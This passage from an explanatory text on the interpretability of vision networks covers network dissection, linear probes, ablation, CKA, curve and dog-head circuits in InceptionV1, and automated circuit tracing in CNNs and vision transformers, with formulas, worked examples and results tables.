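| Convolution 1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 37% |
| Convolution 2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 0 | 22 | 6 | 56% |
| Convolution 3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 13 | 109 | 17 | 54% |
| Convolution 4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 17 | 127 | 23 | 59% |
| Convolution 5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 16 | 114 | 29 | 71% |

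Colour units make up 63% of the interpretable units in the first layer and 6% in the fifth, while object units rise from 4% to 59%. This agrees with the pictures from feature visualisation, but the layers overlap a great deal in the kinds of unit they contain. The third layer has over a hundred object units alongside 44 colour units. A quarter of the fifth layer's units have no valid description.

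The algorithm named units less well than people did, particularly in the lower layers. Raters accepted 82% of the human descriptions in the first layer and 91% in the fifth. Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early units detect, and a unit that detects something outside the vocabulary gets a low score even if it responds consistently.

### Rotating the axes of a layer

Bau and colleagues also used the method to test whether single units are more interpretable than mixtures of units. They replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of them. If $f(I)$ is the layer's original activity, the new activity is $Qf(I)$, where $Q$ is a random rotation of the 256-dimensional space. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it exactly by applying the reverse rotation $Q^{\mathsf T}$ before its own weights. If most directions corresponded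 to interpretable concepts, the mixtures should match about as many concepts as the units did.

The rotated directions matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. The number of matches declined as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues then retrained the layers above on either the original or the rotated activity and got almost the same accuracy, 51.9% and 51.7% respectively.

The result contradicts the 2013 finding that random combinations of units are as easy to interpret as the units themselves. Units may differ from combinations because rectification acts on each unit separately, which distinguishes the units' axes from other directions. But the test compared units only with random combinations, so a carefully chosen set of directions might still match concepts better than the units do.

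The number of detectors also depended on how the network was trained. Networks trained on places had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs developed almost no colour detectors, since its input had no colour. *Batch normalisation*, which rescales each unit's activity during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy was slightly higher with it (50.5% versus 50.0%). A network can evidently classify just as well with fewer units that match a human concept.

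### Replacing the hand-made labels

With hand-labelled regions, the method works only for images and concepts that someone has labelled. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) replaced the hand labels with a segmentation network that marks 1,825 concepts in any photograph. They applied the method to VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, units matched 28 object classes, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours.

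One unit in the last layer matched aeroplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, such as airfields and hangars. Bau and colleagues tested it on ImageNet photographs that the network had never seen. A threshold on the unit's highest response separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. This test is better evidence for calling it an aeroplane unit than a set of the images that excite it most, because accuracy falls when the unit misses aeroplanes or responds strongly to other objects.

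The pattern of more objects in later layers doesn't hold for every kind of network. In a network that generates pictures of kitchens, units in a middle layer matched the most objects and parts. The last layers of such a network produce pixels, so there is less reason to expect object units there.

Later methods do without fixed regions. Some use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to find words for a unit. According to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), these methods still depend on a list of concepts chosen in advance and miss subtle ones that CLIP can't represent. The study instead used human annotations of 6,600 vision transformer features, and found the same general shift from colours and lines in early layers to objects in later ones. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and some responded to things like the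 gap between two objects.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) describes using a vision-language model to judge whether a unit responds to one feature or to several unrelated ones, based on the 20 images, out of 50,000, that excite the unit most. Labelling units this way takes little effort, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that one can explain any single number computed from an image in the same way, including the value along a direction across many units. But the top images give no information about the unit's moderate responses.

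### Linear probes

A concept that no single unit matches may still be present in the layer as a whole. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, tested for this by training a separate linear classifier, a *linear probe*, on the activity of each layer. If $h_k$ is the list of numbers that layer $k$ produces for an image, the probe computes

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b),$$

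where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$ to predict the image's label, and the network itself stays fixed. The probe's error on new images shows how well a weighted sum of the layer's outputs can separate the classes.

They applied probes to ResNet-50, which consists mainly of *residual blocks*. Each block computes a correction $r(x)$ and adds it to its input $x$, so it outputs $x + r(x)$. The probes' error on ImageNet fell steadily through the network's 16 blocks, from 94% after the first to 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last.

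The size of the layers could explain part of this decline, but it was probably not the main cause. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over all positions, which left the probe with 256 numbers in the early blocks and 2,048 in the last three. Between the seventh and eighth blocks, the number of channels doubles from 512 to 1,024, but the error hardly changed (76% and 77%). The error then fell to 51% over the next five blocks, which all have 1,024 channels.

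Later layers are better for classification even though no layer can contain more information about the label than the one before it. The improvement comes from rearranging the information into a form that a weighted sum can use. Training requires this form only at the input to the final classifier, so its gradual appearance in the middle layers is a by-product.

An untrained network can also improve a probe's accuracy. In a small network for handwritten digits, the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% as the images passed through layers with random starting weights. High probe accuracy in one layer is therefore weak evidence that training gave the layer a particular function, unless the probe is less accurate on an untrained copy.

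Probes can reveal faults that don't show up in a network's final accuracy. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a connection that bypassed the first half. The network learned its task, but the probes showed that the bypassed layers passed on no useful signal.

### Information that the network doesn't use

A probe shows what someone could extract from a layer. The network may do nothing with it. Suppose a layer has two units, and let $d$ be 1 if the photograph shows a dog and $g$ be 1 if it shows grass, with each being 0 otherwise. The units respond as $a_1 = d$ and $a_2 = g$, and the network computes its dog score as

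$$s = 2a_1 + 0\,a_2.$$

A probe trained to detect grass would be right every time, but grass has no effect on the score.

*Ablation* tests whether a network uses part of itself by removing that part, usually by setting a unit's output to zero, and measuring how the network's answers change. In this example, ablating $a_2$ changes nothing, while ablating $a_1$ makes the score zero for every dog, even though the probes for grass and dogs would have looked equally successful.

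An ablation that does have an effect is harder to interpret. If the units are instead $a_1 = d + g$ and $a_2 = g$, and the score is $s = a_1 - a_2$, the score still equals $d$, so grass still has no influence on the answer. If we ablate $a_2$, the score becomes $d + g$, and a cat on grass gets the same score as a dog on bare ground. $a_2$ is necessary only because it cancels the grass signal in $a_1$. Someone who knew only that $a_2$ detects grass and that removing it causes errors might wrongly conclude that the network treats grass as evidence for dogs.

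Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. They recommend stating what operation a component performs and predicting which later quantities should and shouldn't change when it is altered. In the example, the prediction would be that errors appear only in photographs with grass. They also warn that an ablation measures the response of the whole network. In language models, later parts partly compensate for the removal of earlier ones, so a small effect doesn't prove that the removed component did nothing.

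### Do selective units matter more?

Units that respond mainly to one class are the easiest to name, so it would be convenient if they were also the most important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit is as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average response to the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 4 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 3/5, or 0.6. Morcos and colleagues then ablated units one at a time and compared the damage with the selectivity.

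In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation was close to zero (0.095). In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so selective units tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods that focus on highly selective units, including activation maximisation, may mislead.

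They acknowledge that their measure is limited because it concerns classes rather than features. A unit that detects fur would have low selectivity in a network that distinguishes many furry animals, but it could be easy to interpret and very useful.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected that overall accuracy hides the damage that removing a unit does to particular classes. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on bedrooms and 23 on youth hostels. For more than half the units in the fifth layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing more selective units did more damage to the class most affected.

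With only 200 test images per class, the largest drop among 365 classes will sometimes be large by luck. The damaged classes usually fit the pictures of the unit, which is reassuring. In 2020, Bau and colleagues dealt with the problem more directly by choosing the important units on the training images and measuring the damage on separate ones. For the class "ski resort", the four most important units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network was tested on telling ski resorts from all other scenes, so guessing would give 50%.

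| Units removed, out of 512 | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other classes gave similar results. Removing each class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average. The two sides of the debate can both be right, because a unit that is vital to a few classes can have little effect on average accuracy across hundreds.

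Ablating one unit at a time can also understate the importance of a property that several units share. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, removed whole groups of units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, and each removal impaired recognition in a different way. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) instead pushed 15% of a model's face-selective units towards their response to faces, which made the model report a face in nearly every image.

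A trained network may use interpretable units, such as class-selective ones, even if it could have learned the task without them. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need class-selective units by adding a penalty for selectivity to the training loss. The networks did not need these units to perform well, and in some cases learning them made performance worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later found that selectivity does help during the first passes through the training data.

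### Comparing whole layers

To find out whether two networks have learned the same thing in a given layer, we can't compare them unit by unit, because unit 12 in one has no particular relation to unit 12 in the other. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), avoids this by comparing relations between images. Let each row of the table $X$ hold one layer's activity for one of $n$ images, and let $Y$ do the same for another layer. The products

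$$K = XX^{\mathsf T}, \qquad L = YY^{\mathsf T}$$

hold one number for every pair of images, which is high when the layer responds to both images strongly and in a similar way. After subtracting averages with the matrix $H = I_n - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T}$, where $I_n$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, the similarity is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle HKH,\, HLH\rangle}{\lVert HKH\rVert\,\lVert HLH\rVert}.$$

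The angle brackets mean multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is 1 when both layers give the same pattern of similarities between images, and near 0 when the patterns have nothing in common.

Rotating a layer leaves its CKA score unchanged, since $(XQ)(XQ)^{\mathsf T} = XX^{\mathsf T}$. AlexNet's fifth layer and its rotated version would therefore be identical under CKA, even though the rotated version matched 80% fewer concepts. This helps when comparing networks whose units come in a different order, but it means that CKA can't be used to determine whether a layer's units are interpretable. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes that rescaling the whole layer also leaves the score unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others does not.

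Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random weights. In 2021 Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues used it to compare vision transformers with ResNets. The ResNets' early and late layers differed clearly, whereas the transformers' layers were much more alike throughout. Researchers can also use a similarity measure to track one network during training. Alain and Bengio describe earlier work that used a related measure and found that the early layers reached their final form well before the later ones. Zeiler and Fergus had seen the same order in their pictures.

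A low score does not necessarily mean that two layers represent different things. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, studied layers in which superposition packs $n$ features into $m$ units. They proved that CKA then depends on how each network packs its features into units as well as on which features it has. For two networks with identical features and independent random packings, the expected score is roughly

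$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{m}{n} \qquad \text{when } m \text{ is much smaller than } n.$$

Two layers that each pack the same 1,000 features into 100 units would score about 0.1, even though one could recover the same features from both as long as few are active at a time. In simulations, Liu and colleagues also found that two networks sharing only some features could score higher than two sharing all of them, if the pair sharing all of them was more compressed.

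It is unclear how much this distorts comparisons of real networks, because the formula assumes unrelated packings, and networks with similar architectures and training data may well pack features in similar ways. Liu and colleagues tested two families of pretrained vision models, DINO and CLIP, using linear regression instead of CKA. Features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from one model usually predicted the other model's activity better than the first model's raw activity did. This fits their theory, but they had trained the autoencoders partly to reproduce each model's activity from the other's, so the features might have predicted better even without superposition.

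The same problem affects comparisons between layers of one network. If later layers pack features more tightly, as the polysemantic units of InceptionV1 suggest, some of the difference between early and late layers may come from the packing.

### Deleting, reordering and resetting layers

A more drastic test is to remove a layer from a trained network. In 2016 Veit, Wilber and Belongie did this to VGG and to residual networks without retraining them. Deleting a single layer from VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a single block from a residual network usually made little difference, except at the few blocks where the feature maps shrink. The error rose gradually as they deleted or reordered more blocks.

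The architecture explains much of this contrast. Two successive residual blocks compute

$$x + r_1(x) + r_2\big(x + r_1(x)\big).$$

Deleting the first of two residual blocks leaves $x + r_2(x)$, so the second block still receives an input much like those it received in training. Two successive layers of VGG compute $r_2(r_1(x))$, so deleting the first gives the second a kind of input it never received in training. The resulting collapse in VGG's accuracy shows that each layer depends on the format of the previous layer's output, but not that each layer has a different function.

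Veit and colleagues interpreted a residual network as a collection of many shorter networks. A signal can pass through or around each block, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ routes from input to output, and deleting one block leaves half of them intact. Another interpretation is that successive blocks refine the same representation a little at a time. The steady decline in probe error within ResNet-50 fits this interpretation. So does the tolerance for swapped blocks, since the order of small corrections should matter less than the order of distinct steps.

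In 2019 Zhang, Bengio and Singer reset the weights of one layer in a trained network to the random values they had before training. Resetting some layers caused almost no loss of accuracy, while resetting others reduced accuracy to chance. New random values usually reduced accuracy more than the original ones did. A layer that can be reset with little loss may still do something useful, as the random layers did for Alain and Bengio's probes. But the layers around it have learned to work with its particular initial weights, and most of what training added is in those layers.

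### Whether layers have distinct jobs

The layers of networks trained end to end mostly seem to overlap in what they do. The share of object units rises with depth and classes become easier to separate, but neither measurement changes sharply enough to mark one layer as the place where textures end and objects begin. In a residual network, it makes more sense to assign a distinct role to the group of blocks between two changes in feature map size than to any single block, since the other blocks in a group often still work when one is removed. Even that division is less clear in vision transformers, whose layers are more alike.

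Individual units and small groups have more definite functions, at least for particular classes. The snow, mountain, house and tree units account for much of VGG-16's ability to recognise ski resorts. But a list of important units doesn't explain how earlier layers detect snow, or how the network combines snow with mountains to recognise a ski resort, because both depend on the weights between units.

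## Tracing circuits through the weights

Someone who knows what the units in one layer detect can try to read from the weights how the next layer combines them. Olah and colleagues set out this programme in 2020. They define a *circuit* as a set of features in successive layers and the weights that connect them, and they make three claims.

1. Features are the basic unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions in a layer's activity, often to single units, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
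2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. Olah and colleagues call this *universality*.

"Zoom In" describes its three claims as "deliberately speculative" and compares them to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. It supports the claims about features and circuits with detailed examples from InceptionV1, but calls its evidence for universality anecdotal. It reports two kinds of early unit, including one that detects curves, in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet. If different networks don't learn similar features and circuits, researchers have to start again with every new network.

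### Whether the curve detectors detect curves

The most thoroughly studied example is a family of ten units in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each seems to detect curves that face a particular direction and have a radius of about 60 pixels, although the network was trained without labels for curves. Researchers chose these units partly because curves are easy to draw and the layer is close enough to the pixels to follow every connection back to the image.

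Activation maximisation produces images of curves for these units, even when the objective includes a term that rewards variety. Olah and colleagues regard this as evidence that curves cause the units to respond, since the search adds features to an image only because they raise the response. That argument is weaker than it looked in 2020 because a network can process synthetic images very differently from photographs, so the other tests matter more.

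The team examined unit 379 on ImageNet photographs. It responds at about 11% of positions, usually weakly. Many of the photographs that activate it most show clocks, so it's unclear from those images alone whether it detects clocks or curves. The team then multiplied each earlier unit's activity by its weight, and pictures of these contributions showed that unit 379 was responding to the curved outlines.

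One of the researchers also took more than 800 image patches, the same number from each range of response, and labelled them by hand without seeing the unit's responses. He labelled each patch as a curve, an imperfect curve, a curve facing another way or something unrelated. The patches that produced strong responses were almost all curves, and those that produced the most negative sums were almost all curves turned more than 45 degrees from the unit's preferred direction.

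Strong responses are so rare, however, that most of the curves in the dataset probably fall where the unit responds weakly or not at all. The team thought that labelling errors explained part of this. They also argued that a rare strong response affects later layers more than a common weak one, and weighted each response level $a$ by its size as well as its probability $p(a)$:

$$\text{share due to curves} = \frac{\sum_a a\,p(a)\,P(\text{curve}\mid a)}{\sum_a a\,p(a)}.$$

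If a unit responds at level 10 in 9% of cases and at level 500 in 0.1%, the weak responses contribute 0.9 to its average activation and the strong ones contribute 0.5, despite being 90 times rarer. Measured by contribution to average activation, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of unit 379's activity. Some of the remaining patches contained faint curves that the labeller had missed. A sceptic could still argue that the label "curve detector" is well supported for strong responses but much less so for weak ones, where people also did badly at predicting units from pictures.

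Drawn images avoid the problem of rare curves because the researcher controls every property. The team varied the direction and radius of a curve and recorded each unit's response.

- The best drawn curves excited a unit by up to 24 standard deviations above its average response to the dataset.
- Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference.
- The units tolerated a wide range of radii. They responded partially to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius, but only within a narrow range of angles.
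- A sharp corner excited a unit weakly, mainly when one of its sides lay along the preferred curve. Rounding the corner off raised the response.

In another test, the team rotated photographs that excited one unit. As that unit's response faded, the response of the next unit in the family rose, so the units seem to detect rotated versions of the same thing. The ten units don't cover every direction. Units that respond to curves in two directions partly fill the gaps, and sparse autoencoders have since found more curve features there.

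Barely visible changes in the direction or radius of the drawn curves sometimes shifted a unit's response by several standard deviations. The units do detect curves, but their responses vary less smoothly than one would expect from the label.

### How earlier layers build a curve detector

InceptionV1 has units that respond to curves in four successive layers.

| Layer | Units that respond to curves | Response to the opposite direction |
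|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | Small concentric curves, and edges with short lines sticking out of them | Weak |
| mixed3a | Early curve detectors | Weak |
| mixed3b | The ten full curve detectors | None |
| mixed4a | Curves that belong to objects, such as the rims of cups and pans | Varies |

Earlier filters detect edges at various angles. Edges combine into simple lines, which combine into better line detectors and early curve detectors. Both feed the full curve detectors in mixed3b.

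To read the last step, Olah and colleagues had to deal with a complication in the architecture. The branch of mixed3b that contains the curve detectors first mixes the channels at each position into a smaller number, and then applies 5×5 filters to the result. They multiplied the two sets of weights together,

$$W_{j,c}(u,v) = \sum_b W^{(5\times5)}_{j,b}(u,v)\; W^{(1\times1)}_{b,c},$$

to get a single 5×5 grid of weights from each unit $c$ in mixed3a to each curve detector $j$. This ignores a rectification between the two steps, so the grid is an approximation.

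The grids show an arc of positive weights from early detectors that face the same way as the full detector, and an arc of negative weights from those that face the opposite way. The full detector in effect checks for a suitable piece of curve at each point along the arc.

A simplified example shows what this achieves. Suppose that an early detector responds with 1 to a curve facing its own way and 0.2 to one facing the opposite way, and that the full detector looks at five positions along the arc. It adds the responses of the matching early detector and subtracts those of the opposite one, and its bias is −1. The preferred curve gives

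$$5 \times (1 - 0.2) - 1 = 3,$$

while the opposite curve gives $5 \times (0.2 - 1) - 1 = -5$, which rectification turns into zero. A short fragment that matches at only one position gives 0.8 − 1, which also becomes zero. The negative weights could therefore explain why the early detectors respond weakly to the opposite direction and the full ones don't.

The pattern of weights rotates with the direction each curve detector faces, so one explanation covers all ten. Olah and colleagues call this symmetry *equivariance*. Many of the units that feed into the curve detectors also come in rotated sets, and by one estimate the symmetry reduces how much needs explaining about fiftyfold.

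Later units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces take input from the curve detectors at the expected positions, which fits the label. But the curve detectors also have many smaller input weights whose purpose Olah and colleagues don't know. A hundred weights of 0.01 can together matter as much as one weight of 1, so the visible arc may not be the complete explanation.

### Building the detectors by hand

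One way to test such an account is to build the circuit from it and see whether it works. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this in *Curve Circuits* (2021), choosing the weights themselves instead of copying them from InceptionV1. According to Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), a short Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of units across five layers. The program could generate the circuit's roughly 50,000 weights from a few rules because so many units are rotated copies of one another.

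*Curve Circuits* compares the artificial units with the learned ones on drawn curves of varying radius and direction, and finds that the units respond in approximately the same way. The artificial units are less robust to changes in colour and texture, which have little effect on the learned units.

The working hand-set copy shows that the described method is sufficient to detect curves, though another method presumably could too. The arcs of positive and negative weights in the trained network are evidence that InceptionV1 uses the described method. Together, the copy and the weights make a strong case for this explanation of how the units detect shape. The copy evidently captured less well how the learned units ignore colour and texture.

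### Joining left-facing and right-facing dog heads

A circuit further up InceptionV1 recognises dog heads whichever way they face. The network devotes many units to dogs because ImageNet includes over a hundred dog breeds. Olah and colleagues found that the circuit has two mirrored pathways over three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The simplest solution would have been to look for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. At each step, the units of one pathway inhibit those of the other. Units in the next layer take positive input from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way.

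The logic is easiest to see with inhibition at full strength. Let $l$ and $r$ be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at the same place. The two pathways and the unit that joins them compute

$$L = \max(0,\, l - r), \qquad R = \max(0,\, r - l), \qquad H = L + R = |l - r|.$$

A clear head facing either way gives $H = 1$, but a jumble of parts that supports both directions equally gives $H = 0$. The inhibition in the real network is weaker, and Olah and colleagues say only that the circuit shows some of this either-but-not-both behavior.

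The positions of the weights also make sense. A unit that detects a head with a neck responds to the head only on the correct side of the neck. Where the pathways join, the weights for each pathway extend from the centre in a different direction, so the snouts end up in the same place.

If this account is right, damaging one pathway should impair recognition only of animals facing the direction it detects. Olah reports that removing the unit for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify right-facing animals. Probing for "dog" in the same layer would not have suggested that error. The circuit is only part of the explanation, because some eye, fur and snout units also connect to the later head units without passing through either pathway.

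### A car feature spread over dog units

The weights of InceptionV1's car detector, in layer mixed4c, are as readable as those of the curve detectors. In the next layer, the car feature is spread across units that mainly detect dogs, which makes the circuit harder to trace.

Suppose three of these units respond as

$$a_1 = d_1 + 0.4c, \qquad a_2 = d_2 + 0.4c, \qquad a_3 = d_3 + 0.4c,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a car and $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are 1 for three types of dog that never appear together. A later unit can still detect cars by computing $\max(0,\, a_1 + a_2 + a_3 - 1)$. Any one dog gives 1 − 1 = 0, while a car gives 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. The network has lost nothing that it needs, but someone reading the weights would see a unit that adds up three dog detectors and would probably call it a dog unit.

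Olah and colleagues hoped researchers would find a way to "unfold" a network into pure features, or to train networks that don't mix features.

### Objections to the programme

**Tracing circuits takes too much labour.** The team expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. In 2020 Olah estimated that they understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. He also said that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network. The team replied that the basic function of most families is obvious within seconds from a synthetic image and a few photographs, and that the months went into detail. But the experiments on human prediction call such quick judgements into question, and the curve detectors are convincing because of the months of detailed work.

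**The examples are hand-picked.** Anyone might have expected a vision network to detect curves, so critics can charge that researchers find only what they look for. Olah and colleagues answer with *high-low frequency detectors*, units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. They had not predicted these units and were puzzled by them at first. The units seem to help find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds, and Olah and colleagues say the tests they used for curves work on them too. This is a reasonable answer to the charge, but it is weaker evidence about the 7,000 or so units that the team did not yet understand well.

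Circuit tracing can also work beyond the early layers, as in the dog-head circuit, though that circuit has been tested less thoroughly. Controlled stimuli are harder to draw for later layers, since showing dog heads at chosen angles requires a three-dimensional model. Olah and colleagues say that reading the weights remains easy, but that holds only if the labels for the layer below are right.

Tracing a circuit doesn't explain the network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues accept that a claim about one circuit covers far less than a claim about the whole model, but they say that editing the weights can show a circuit claim to be false. They hope researchers can eventually break claims about a whole model down into claims about circuits, though nobody has yet done this for InceptionV1.

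### Finding circuits automatically

Later researchers have mostly tried to automate the manual work. Their programs search a network for the units or connections involved in recognising something, then test whether the resulting circuit is *faithful*, usually by checking that the network still does the task when only the circuit works normally. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) describes a method by Rajaram and colleagues that builds one circuit from a few example images. The method measures the connection between units in adjacent layers by multiplying activity by gradient. Kwon and colleagues wanted a separate circuit for each thing in an image.

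1. Run the image through the network and select the units whose response ranks in the top 1% of their responses to all images. Each becomes the root of a circuit.
2. Set a root unit to zero and record how far each unit in the next layer falls. Ignore any that rise.
3. Keep the units with exceptionally large falls.
4. Of these, keep only units that share an above-average number of their most exciting images with the root.
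5. Repeat from each unit that was kept, until no more connections pass both tests.

A photograph of a scoreboard yielded 17 circuits in a ResNet-50, including one each for sky, flags and clocks. To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues set all the units in them to zero and measured the network's raw class score, averaged over 100 images. They compared this score with the score after removing an equal number of other units.

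| Units set to zero | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG-19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| Random units | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |
| Units outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |
| Units in the circuits | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |

The circuits clearly contain units that matter for these images. But removing randomly chosen units is a weak comparison, because many of them will barely respond to the image, while the search starts with units that respond unusually strongly. A harder test would remove equally active units that the program had rejected.

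A more useful demonstration used a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, that ResNet-50 had labelled a soccer ball. Silencing a circuit whose units respond to soccer balls raised the score for the correct breed, as did amplifying a circuit for the dog. In a survey of 33 people, over 90% found the connections between units appropriate.

These circuits contain less information than those traced by hand. Step 2 ignores units whose activation rises when the root is silenced, so the program can't detect inhibition. It would find that both head pathways feed the joint dog-head unit, but miss that they suppress each other.

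### Connections in vision transformers

A vision transformer suits a different approach because of how its components are connected. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which move information between patches, and an *MLP block*, a small network that processes each patch separately. Every component adds its output to a running total that all later components read. The contribution of component $u$ to the input of a later component $v$ is therefore a separate term in a sum, and a program can change that term without changing what $u$ contributes to any other component.

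Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, use this to find the connections that matter for a class. They take photographs $x$ of, say, corgis, and make a copy $\tilde{x}$ of each in which another program has cut out the dog and filled the hole with plausible background. If $r_u(x)$ is what component $u$ adds to the total, the input to $v$ becomes

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \big[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \,\big],$$

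where $i_{uv}$ is 1 for connections in the circuit and 0 for the rest. The program tries removing each connection in turn, and leaves it out if the score for "corgi" hardly changes.

In a standard transformer trained on ImageNet, the circuits kept nearly perfect accuracy on their own class with fewer than 10% of the connections. The best competing method, which uses gradients to estimate each connection's importance, needed about ten times as many for similar accuracy. The remaining connections still carry the signals they would carry for the photograph without the dog. The result therefore shows that a small share of the connections carries the difference the dog makes, but not that those connections could recognise a corgi by themselves.

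Related classes had similar circuits. The circuits for two breeds of corgi shared far more connections with each other than with the circuit for revolvers. But repeating the search for the same class with different photographs gave circuits whose intersection over union was only 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.6, two circuits of 100 connections each share 75. Żukowska and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, where several routes can perform the same function. It could also mean that the search is sensitive to the choice of photographs.

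Żukowska and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from using the circuits to change a model's behaviour. Writing a word on a picture can make models such as CLIP name the word instead of the object. They found the circuits that carried this effect for 13 words and suppressed the activity associated with the added text.

| Type of added text | Attacks that succeed, before and after | Accuracy on ordinary images, before and after |
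|---|---|---|
| Large | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Small | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Around the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

Random circuits of the same size had no such effect, so the traced circuits evidently include routes that carry information from the text. Tracing them doesn't show what the heads and blocks along those routes compute, and each head or block is much larger than a single convolutional unit.

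Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, replace each MLP block with a *transcoder*, an auxiliary network trained to produce the same output as a sum of learned features. They then trace the score for a word back through those features. Their images are icons for abstract words, such as a red face with flames for "angry". In CLIP, features for colours and shapes contribute most in every layer, but the share of features for objects, text and abstract ideas grows steadily with depth. They found no layer where one kind abruptly replaces another. For icons that consist mainly of written words, the model uses a distinct route, from simple visual features to features for text.

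To test the circuits, Ding and colleagues added random noise to the features that carried half of the traced contribution. At a fairly high noise level, the probability of the correct word fell about sevenfold, while the same noise on randomly chosen features had an effect at least thousands of times smaller. Keeping only the circuit was not enough to restore the score, but it recovered almost completely when they also kept the most active 3–4% of the features outside the circuit. They conclude that the circuit is necessary but not the whole mechanism. Like Kwon and colleagues, they trace only positive contributions, which might explain some of what is missing.

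### Making circuits stable

If a circuit changes when someone swaps a few photographs, it may describe the photographs as much as the network. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a remedy that works with any search program. They delete each example image with probability $p$, run the search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times with different deletions. A unit enters the final circuit only if they can be confident that the search selects it with a probability above a threshold $\tau$. They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, the decision to include such a unit would stay the same after any $r$ additions, removals or replacements of images, where

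$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

With their usual settings for vision, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the fraction is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. Covering more changes requires deleting more images each time, which works only with a large set of examples. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the circuit is correct, since a program that always returned the same wrong units would satisfy it.

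The circuits did improve in practice. Anani and colleagues searched a ResNet-101 for circuits for 100 ImageNet classes. For each circuit, they set all units outside it to zero and measured accuracy on images of its class.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| OOD-CV (unusual conditions) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

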